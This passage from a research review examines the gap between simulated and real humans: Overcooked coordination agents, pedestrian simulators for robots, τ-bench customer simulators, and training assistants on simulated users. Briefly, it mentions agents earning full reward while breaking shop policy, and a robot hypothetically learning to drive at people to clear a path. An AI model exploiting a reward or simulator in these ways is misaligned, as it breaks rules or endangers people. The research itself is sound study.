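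The human-trained agent began in self-play, training with a copy of itself, and the team then gradually replaced the copy with the first human model. From then on, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's choices as part of the environment. Another group of agents trained with a population of other agents instead of a single copy.

In simulation, the self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model standing in for a human. They had trouble matching even the behaviour-cloned model, which was trained to imitate people rather than to earn reward. The agent trained with a human model did clearly better. Part of its advantage may have come from the test, because the stand-in was the same kind of model as its training partner and learned from the same kind of data.

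The team then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-trained agent scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Across all five, its advantages over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agents were statistically significant. In some kitchens, people paired with it scored higher than pairs of people did.

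One kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, has two pots, and the self-play agents had learned to use only the upper one. People used both, so an agent would wait at the upper pot for a soup while its partner filled the lower one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central counter, the self-play agents usually went one way round for a given part of the task. They kept running into people coming the other way, as in the corridor problem, except that here the person could end the deadlock by giving way. The human-trained agent used both pots and, when carrying onions, tended to fit in with the person's choice of route.

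The difference between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learn. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always went right and then down, even when someone was standing in the way. People noticed this during the game and kept clear. The stand-in human could not learn, so the simulated test probably exaggerated how badly self-play agents do with people. For the same reason, the human-trained agent had no chance to learn how to take advantage of a partner who adapts.

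Training with a human model also helps less when the model is poor. The agent trained this way did less well in the two kitchens where behaviour cloning had imitated people badly. In a separate simulated test, a planning program did well when it had the right model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it relied on one human model and played with the other.

### Unfamiliar situations and incompatible conventions

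The human model used in the Overcooked experiments behaves more randomly than a copy of the agent, so training with it leads to a wider range of situations. This variety, rather than the model's resemblance to people, may also explain most of the benefit. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely.

Later work suggests that variety in training matters more than previously thought. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons an agent may fail with a new partner. The agent and its partner may follow incompatible conventions, or the partner may do something harmless but unusual, such as taking a different path, that leads to a situation the agent never encountered in training.

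A guessing game illustrates the second reason. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob must name the animal. Whichever button she presses, Bob can work out the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the pair don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Self-play agents still fail with new partners, because each Bob has only learned to read the few bulbs that his own Alice lit during training.

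To find out which reason applied in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play, collected states from games between different agents, and then started training episodes from these states. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, so different agents could not develop shared conventions. Starting from these states removed much of the cross-play loss in the original game. They concluded that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states and is a poor test of coordination.

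In Coordination Ring, a kitchen where cooks must choose between going clockwise and anticlockwise, the average cross-play score doubled to 198. This was still well below the 269 that agents scored with their own copies.

The team then designed OvercookedV2, in which cooks have to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby squares. Soups can have different ingredients, and an indicator shows the current recipe, but in the new kitchens only one cook can see it. Starting positions can vary, and delivering the wrong soup costs points. There are three types of kitchen:

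- In the "button" kitchens, the informed cook can pay a small penalty to show the recipe to both.
- In the "feedback" kitchens there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play.
- In the "demonstration" kitchens, the other cook has to infer the recipe from what the informed cook puts in the pot.

The table gives average scores for ten self-play agents in each kitchen. The last column is for agents trained from the wider range of starting states.

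| Kitchen | With own copy | With a new partner | With a new partner, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original Overcooked** | | | |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |
| **OvercookedV2** | | | |
| Button, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
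| Button, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 |
| Feedback, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Feedback, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| Demonstration, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 |

In all the button and feedback kitchens, agents averaged below zero with new partners, so they would have done better to stand still. Wider training helped a lot in only one of the six new kitchens. Results also varied greatly from pair to pair, as one would expect if some pairs happened to share a convention. Other-play and a method that trains with a population of partners raised most of the cross-play scores, but neither came close to the scores of self-play agents paired with copies of themselves.

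Recordings of the games show that self-play agents had developed private codes, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. With a partner from another training run, some agents stopped moving, and others repeatedly delivered the wrong soup. The wrong deliveries continued even in the feedback kitchens, where the cooks could have used the result of each delivery to correct the code. In self-play, an agent's partner is a copy that soon shares its code, so the agent has little reason to learn how to repair a misunderstanding.

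All the scores in the table come from pairs of AI agents, and people may behave differently from either agent in a pair. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents trained by Gessler and colleagues scored no lower with new partners, yet in the same kitchen Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents waiting at the wrong pot. The two teams trained different agents, so the comparison is loose. But if every training run produces the same habit, cross-play will not reveal that people do something else.

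Gessler and colleagues also tested the agents that Carroll's team had released, including those trained on recorded human games. When a player left plates on several counters, the agents often stood in a corner or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. This informal check suggests that training on a few recorded games had not prepared even the human-trained agents for a slightly untidy kitchen. Trials with people still use the original game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73 people to play in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, the two kitchens with the largest cross-play losses. Participants also reported whether each agent got in their way or frustrated them, which a score alone may not show.

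### Partners who are always right

Training partners can also be too reliable. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) trained an agent to learn from others in a simulated 3D landscape. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode and that it does not know at the start. A correct visit earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1 point. A random guess at the order is right one time in three with four spheres and one time in twelve with five.

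The agent can avoid this guesswork by following an expert, a scripted partner that knows the order. In training, the expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent also learned to remember the route. But the expert always followed the correct order while it was present.

Shah and colleagues later replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it as the penalties mounted, and scored far worse than a random policy. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent still moved around the obstacles as skilfully as before, and its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

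The reward was correct here, and Shah and colleagues present the case as goal misgeneralisation. But the failure also depended on the simulation, in which the partner was never wrong. Under that condition, "follow the partner" and "follow the partner as long as doing so earns reward" earn the same reward, so training could not favour the second, more cautious rule. The network was also trained to predict its partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

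Tests with human movement could not have exposed the problem, because a member of the original team who knew the correct order recorded the demonstrations. The agent followed them successfully, so it had transferred only to human partners who were as reliable as the scripted ones.

### Robots among pedestrians

A robot crossing a busy hall depends on what other people do, and a mistake can injure someone. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys more than 100 studies that use reinforcement learning for this task, most of which train the robot among scripted pedestrians. The most popular simulator, CrowdNav, moves its pedestrians by one of two rules. In the social force model, a destination attracts each pedestrian, while obstacles and other people repel them. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, each pedestrian chooses a velocity that avoids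 a collision, assuming everyone else does the same.

The reciprocal rule and the social force model both make pedestrians who can see the robot give way to it. Suppose a robot and a walker need another 60 centimetres of sideways space to pass safely. Under the reciprocal rule, each moves 30 centimetres. A robot trained among such walkers has no reason to move further, because that would only lengthen its route. If a real person is looking at their phone and does not move, the gap is 30 centimetres too small. Under the social force model, a robot could learn to drive straight at people because this clears a path, which would be simulator exploitation. Making the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot causes the opposite error. The robot cannot learn that people usually make room, and may wait indefinitely for a gap in the crowd.

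These examples are hypothetical, and the evidence from real trials is less precise than the evidence from Overcooked. Only about half of the surveyed studies tested their method on a physical robot, and Kabir and Mysorewala report that these had severe difficulty reproducing their simulated results. They link the failures to human behaviour that the simulator lacked, but also to noisy sensors and people hidden from the robot's view. Physical robots also react with a delay that simulated ones do not have. The survey does not separate these causes, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from unrealistic pedestrians. Successful transfer often depended on simplified crowds and hand-tuned simulator settings.

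The survey also found that policies that do well in one type of crowd tend to fail in others, including crowds from cultures where people move and interact differently. In the corridor example, a robot that has learned to step left would do well where most people also step left and badly where they step right.

Some of these failures may not be detected by the usual measures. About 65% of the surveyed studies report how often the robot reaches its goal, and 57% report how often it collides with something. Only 27% measure discomfort or how often the robot enters someone's path, and about 2% measure how natural its movement is. If a robot reaches its goal because people have to jump out of its way, the run is recorded as a success without a collision under the two most common measures.

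## How do simulated users differ from real ones?

Simple rules can steer a simulated pedestrian, but writing rules for everything a customer might type is much harder, so developers usually have a language model play the user. The simplest version is a role-playing simulator, a general assistant model prompted to act as a user. A learned user simulator has had further training on what real users wrote.

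### A simulated customer in τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a well-known role-playing simulator, the customer in *τ-bench*, which tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the simulated customer an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear how much each would save. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

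The conversation then runs as follows:

1. The simulator reads the instruction and writes the customer's opening message.
2. The agent, which has the shop's written policy, either replies or calls a tool, for example to look up an order. Only the agent sees what the tool returns.
3. The simulator writes the customer's next message, based on the instruction and the conversation so far.
4. When the simulator outputs a stop marker, the episode ends and a program checks the result.

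The agent receives a reward of 1 if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain certain facts, and 0 otherwise. In the Davis task, it has to return the bottle, change nothing else and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues warn that an agent can receive a 1 despite breaking policy, such as by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

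The database is ordinary code that always responds in the same way, and the human part of the transition function, h, is whatever the language model writes. The scoring also shapes h, because it works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. As a result, the simulated customers know from the start exactly what they want and what they would accept instead, while many real customers work this out as they go.

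### People in place of the simulator

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *AgentRobustBench*) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. Three separate groups of them each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

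They compared people and simulators on four dimensions of behaviour:

- Communication style covers politeness, the length of messages and how much that length varies.
- Information pattern covers how many details the customer gives and how early.
- Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty and the kinds of questions the customer asks.
- Error reaction covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach.

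Each dimension combines several measures, such as the share of turns that contain a polite word. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its Dice score is

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns, while people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. A perfect match scores 100. The score depends only on the ratio of the two values, so a simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 66.7 whether the behavior is common or rare.

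People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in only 1.0% when simulating users. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. UserLM-8b, a learned simulator, sounded more certain than people, using words of certainty in 10.6% of its turns compared with 1.0% of theirs. It also gave more details, with 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar items per turn, compared with 2.6 for people.

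In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The real user typed just a name and postcode, gave more details only when asked, and needed eight turns. The simulated user, GPT-4o, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent had the wrong flight booking. The real user answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, then asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different route.

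These measures are approximate because they match words and patterns. The error-reaction scores count emotion or a change of approach anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues combine the results into a User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D₁ to D₄ are the average Dice scores for the four dimensions. ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how well the simulator predicts the agent's success with people. The team grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute differences between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each group, weighted by the number of tasks in the group. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The table shows some of the results. Its first row compares the groups of participants with each other,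 which gives a realistic ceiling for how closely a simulator can match people.

| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | 100 · (1 − ECE) | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
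| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7. Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap, and ratings account for almost 4.

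A high index does not guarantee good predictions of the agent's success, and a simulator can predict it well without one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as between two groups of people, but a USI of only 60.3 because it did not behave much like a customer. A developer who only wants to estimate a success rate might therefore choose a different simulator than a developer who wants realistic conversations.

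The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models acting as customers, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues say that such simulators create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. The agent did worse with the four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

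Language models also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the participants, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a scale with three options, more than half of the range. Its overall score was too high by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Why better models are not better customers

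Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Higher-rated models reliably simulated customers more realistically only among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower on the index than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This makes sense if the two tasks call for different skills. People tend to vote for clear and complete answers, while a realistic customer leaves things out and sometimes types only three words. Capability still helps a simulator keep track of its instruction. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest models in the study, had by far the worst calibration error, at 0.339.

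Prompting a model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues tested one such prompt on one model, GPT-5-mini, over 50 tasks. The prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Dou, Galley and colleagues had more success with user profiles. In *SimulatorArena*, a test built on 909 annotated conversations between people and language models, simulators given a profile agreed better with people's evaluations, according to Zhou and colleagues.

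### The automatic reward and people's judgement

τ-bench's reward is supposed to show whether the agent solved the customer's problem. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that earned a 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same in both groups.

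A single reward number has to represent several outcomes. An agent can earn 1 for correctly refusing a request because of shop policy, even if the customer leaves without what they wanted. Requiring an exact match with one final database also penalises any other solution that the customer would have accepted. The reward doesn't measure whether the conversation was pleasant or slow.

However, a customer may be satisfied even though the agent recorded the wrong item, and in that case the database check is more accurate than the customer's rating. Later audits also found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards. The disagreement between the reward and people's ratings therefore shows that the reward is a poor measure of satisfaction, but it doesn't show how often the reward is factually wrong.

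### Which people does the simulator resemble?

The participants in that study all lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their main language. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks taken from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

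The team first tested how much the choice of simulator matters by running the same agent on all 115 retail tasks with different models playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have seen the benchmark during training, which could explain part of the gap.

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how many of five simulated runs the agent had succeeded in, from none to all five, so its average success rate in simulation was 50%. Its success rate with American participants was 45.2%, but the direction of the simulator's error depended on difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.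 For young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulator also overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the team used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to make the comparison. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the hardest group will include tasks that are easier than they looked. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look too easy. It does not explain the shortfall at 60%. The average for all retail tasks was about 68%, so chance was more likely to raise that group's success rate. However, there were only three tasks at each level.

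Comparisons between groups of people do not have this problem, because the simulated rates are the same for everyone. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. Because the team selected participants by both race and dialect, the results cannot show that dialect alone was responsible.

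For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator's overall rate of 50% was almost exactly right, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The calibration error for these speakers was still 11.7 points, compared with 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. Success rates in Kenya, Nigeria and India did not differ significantly from each other or from those of young Americans.

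The simulated customers wrote messages of about the same average length as people, but they used polite words in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The team also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of those with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. In most of the failures with people, the participant had made the mistake, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and might miss the need to help confused customers.

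Asking the simulator to be less polite changed the measured difficulty of 11 of the 18 tasks. The new prompt improved calibration for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened it for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

### Reactions to a bad agent

A training simulator has to respond to agents that behave badly, because agents often do early in training. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a Google dataset, records how people respond to such agents. It contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes through a chat assistant and reported how they felt at each turn. In about a fifth of the tasks, participants got a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, went off on tangents and searched the catalogue poorly. Reported frustration averaged 0.06 with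 the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

The role-playing simulator had instructions to keep messages short and leave if it became too annoyed. It still stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, according to Meshi and Goldman's (2026) summary of the project for Google. Simulators that drew on recorded human conversations adapted better.

All the simulators were easy to detect. A language model trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and a simple program that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. This does not show that the differences would matter to an agent, because flawless grammar, for example, can reveal a simulator without making the customer's problem any easier to solve.

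Frustration is hard to judge from a transcript. When other people rated how frustrated each shopper had been, their ratings correlated with the shopper's own at only 0.12. A language model's ratings correlated at 0.17, although the model and the human judges agreed fairly well with each other. A simulated shopper whose annoyance seems realistic to an observer may therefore still not match what real shoppers feel, and could give up at a different point than they would.

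### Real users who were not playing a part

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied people with real needs, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of one million exchanges between people and AI assistants. A language model summarised each user's goal, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with a new assistant.

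The comparison covers the whole range of behaviour, not just averages. Another language model described how each user made requests, responded, gave background and wrote. Software then sorted similar descriptions into 500 clusters. If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) · log(P(c) / Q(c))

If P is the distribution of real users' behaviour and Q is the distribution of simulated users' behaviour, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is large when simulated users rarely do things that real users often do. Swapping P and Q measures the opposite error, behaviour that is common in simulation but rare among real users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both errors by comparing P and Q with their average, and is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

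The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two samples of real users was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. For coding, the simulator closest to real users was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a divergence of 0.246. For writing, the closest was UserLM-8b, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test data. Some of the divergence may come from the setup, since the simulated users talked to a different assistant than the real users did and knew the whole goal from the first message.

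Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users who gave orders. Instead, its simulated users were enthusiastic and thankful, and they began and ended with pleasantries. It was better at simulating users who asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions.

As in the τ-bench study, larger models were not reliably more realistic. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and HumanLM-opinion, a learned simulator, were among the best here for coding and did poorly in τ-bench. This may be because τ-bench requires the simulator to follow a detailed instruction, or because the two studies measure behaviour differently. Either way, a good result on one task is weak evidence that a simulator will be realistic on another.

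Many of the simulators also behaved like each other. About 30% of the comparisons between two simulators showed a divergence below 0.10, far lower than the divergence between any simulator and real users. An agent may therefore do well with several simulators only because they share the same errors.

### Why do language models make poor simulated people?

Meshi and Goldman suggest that simulated users are too often polite, patient and complete in their answers because the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant rewards these traits. If so, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had this training, should be more realistic. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users than the assistant version, but they tested only this pair of models.

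Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that the deeper problem is a lack of personal stakes. A model that predicts text about a dispute gains or loses nothing from its outcome, whereas cooperation and conflict arise between people with something to lose. They cite an experiment in which the base version of Llama-3-8B was more cooperative in a game than its assistant version. If assistant training had created the cooperation, one would expect the opposite result. Again, the experiment covers only one pair of models and one game.

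In one pilot study, 540 AI agents drew supplies from a shared stock. Some agents faced lasting consequences because they had to cover their costs from a reserve and left the game if it ran out. When asked afterwards how much they would take if others took little, Llama agents with a reserve gave a figure 12.1 units lower than Llama agents without one. The difference was 8.8 units for Amazon's Nova agents and very small for Claude agents. No agent in any condition chose to free ride by taking the maximum whatever the others did, while roughly 30% of people are free riders in a comparable test.

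The pilot is inconclusive, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. Because of a programming choice, no agent's withdrawals affected the others, so agents had nothing to gain by free riding. The prompt also included arithmetic showing what agents needed to survive, which may explain the change in Llama and Nova.

Another explanation is that a single model averages over a varied population. Some customers are chatty and others curt, but a model that always produces a typical customer will be neither. This fits the missing terse users and the similarity between simulators. It does not easily explain the excess politeness. About 85% of human turns in the τ-bench study contained no polite word, so a model that imitated the typical turn would be less polite than people, not three times as polite. (The population in a model's training data may be more polite than these participants, which would weaken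 this argument.)

The human studies also limit how much of the difference can be attributed to stakes. Participants in τ-bench were blunt and brief even though they did not own the water bottle or need the flight. They did have time and effort at stake, which a language model does not, and this may be why they typed so little. Simulators based on recorded conversations showed more frustration with ConvApparel's bad assistant although they had nothing to lose, so a model can imitate at least some effects of stakes.

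The two comparisons of base and assistant models do not necessarily conflict, since one measured how users write and the other whether they cooperate. Assistant training may explain much of the politeness, while the tendency to cooperate comes from earlier training. A better test would compare several pairs of models on both measures. To test averaging, researchers could give the simulators a realistic mix of personalities and see whether curt and selfish users appear. Downes and colleagues predict that free riders would still be missing. The τ-bench prompts do not test this, because they changed all simulated customers in the same way.

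### Paid participants as stand-ins for customers

Most of these studies compare simulators with people who are playing a role. A person returning their own kettle knows which kettle it is, but a participant has to learn this from a page of instructions and may misread it. Some of the human errors in *Lost in Simulation* may come from such misreadings, in which case agents would do better with real customers than with participants. On the other hand, real customers can leave whenever they like, while participants have a paid task to finish.

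The studies may also have made people more patient or orderly than usual. Google told its shoppers that they were using an experimental prototype that might work badly. It also asked them to act as if shopping for themselves, and *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gave participants the same instruction when collecting a second version of the dataset. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations with poor role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the remaining participants may fit GPT-5's criteria for a good customer more closely than people usually do.

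WildChat avoids these problems because its users had needs of their own, and the simulators were still far from matching those users. But its conversations do not record whether users got what they needed, so they can't be used to check the 63.6% success rate in τ-bench. That rate was measured with people playing customers, and it could be higher or lower with real ones.

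## Does training on simulated users improve behaviour with real people?

A simulator can differ from people and still be useful for training. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, agents trained with crude models of human play did better with real people than agents trained through self-play. The most direct way to test whether this holds for conversation is to train assistants on different simulated users and then let people use them. Few studies have done this, and their results conflict on role-playing simulators.

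### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants to handle the kind of requests found in WildChat, the collection of real conversations with AI assistants. One round of their training has four steps:

1. **Sample an intent.** A language model has summarised in advance what each WildChat user wanted, such as converting a website into a PDF. The simulated user receives this summary and the assistant does not.
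2. **Simulate the conversation.** The simulated user and the assistant take turns until the user produces an end marker or each side has written five messages. Five is enough for 91% of WildChat conversations.
3. **Score it.** Two judge models read the intent and the whole conversation. Each gives a whole number from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant served the intent, and the average is the reward.
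4. **Update the assistant.** The assistant goes through five versions of each conversation, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares them.

GRPO gives conversation i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where Rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If the five rewards are 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the mean is 7.4 and the standard deviation 1.02, so the best conversation has an advantage of about +1.6 and the worst about −1.4. The update makes everything the assistant wrote in the best conversation more likely and everything it wrote in the worst less likely. A clumsy reply in a good conversation therefore gets the same credit as the reply that solved the problem.

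One training run takes about 300 such rounds and 100,000 simulated conversations. Suh and colleagues later paid human participants $10 a session, and at that price 100,000 sessions would have cost $1 million.

The simulated user determines which situations the assistant faces, and the judges determine what counts as handling them well. Either can be wrong, and the resulting behaviour may look the same in both cases.

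### A comparison in which only the simulator varied

Suh and colleagues kept the starting assistant, the judges and the algorithm fixed and changed only the simulated user. They built four versions from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- In plain role-play, the model follows a prompt to act as a user and writes every message itself.
- In role-play with real openings, the first message comes from a WildChat user and the model writes the rest.
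- Role-play with personas also starts from real openings, and usually adds a randomly chosen trait, such as impatience or careless typing.
- The learned simulator starts from real openings too, but has had further training on what WildChat users wrote.

They then recruited 283 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants. Both assistants answered every message, and the conversation continued from the answer the participant picked as better. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. The study covered three assistants: one trained with plain role-play, one trained with the learned simulator, and the model they both started from, called "untrained" here because it had not been through the loop.

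After training on about 100,000 simulated conversations with plain role-play, the assistant won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one, counting a tie as half a win (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). People showed no clear preference, though a small gain is possible. The assistant trained with the learned simulator did moderately better, winning 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with plain role-play (53.4% to 61.1%).

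Participants often said that the assistant trained with the learned simulator gave personal answers that took account of what they had said earlier, though some found the answers too long. They tended to find the assistant trained with role-play thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

The result is limited to assistants with three billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies now deploy, and to conversations in English. The human study also covered only writing, where the learned simulator had its largest advantage in automated tests. In those tests, the assistant trained with the learned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with plain role-play, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. A study of people asking for help with code might therefore have found little or no difference.

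Suh and colleagues appear to have trained each assistant once, so the confidence intervals do not reflect how much the result would vary between training runs. They did repeat the training with a smaller starting model, and the four simulators ranked in the same order in an automated test.

### Testing each assistant with the other simulators

Most earlier studies tested an assistant with the same kind of simulated user it was trained with. Suh and colleagues show how misleading this can be by pairing every assistant with every simulator, much like cross-play tests of game-playing agents. They also added a second learned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations, that was not used to train any of the assistants. The table gives average scores out of 100 from the judges used in training. The last row comes from a separate benchmark, WildBench.

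| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
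| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |
| WildBench requirements met (%) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 61.5 |

The assistant trained with plain role-play scores 88.5 with the simulator it trained with and 72.9 with the learned one. Part of this drop occurs because the learned simulator is harder, as the untrained assistant also loses 7.6 points. The gain over the untrained assistant is a fairer measure, and it falls from 20.0 points to 12.0. The assistant trained with the learned simulator gains at least 20 points with every simulator in the table, including the four it never trained with.

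The gap also widened in longer conversations when the learned simulator played the user. Both assistants' scores fell, but the score of the one trained on role-play with real openings fell faster than that of the one trained with the learned simulator. With the role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same. This is consistent with errors accumulating once a conversation leaves the range the assistant trained on.

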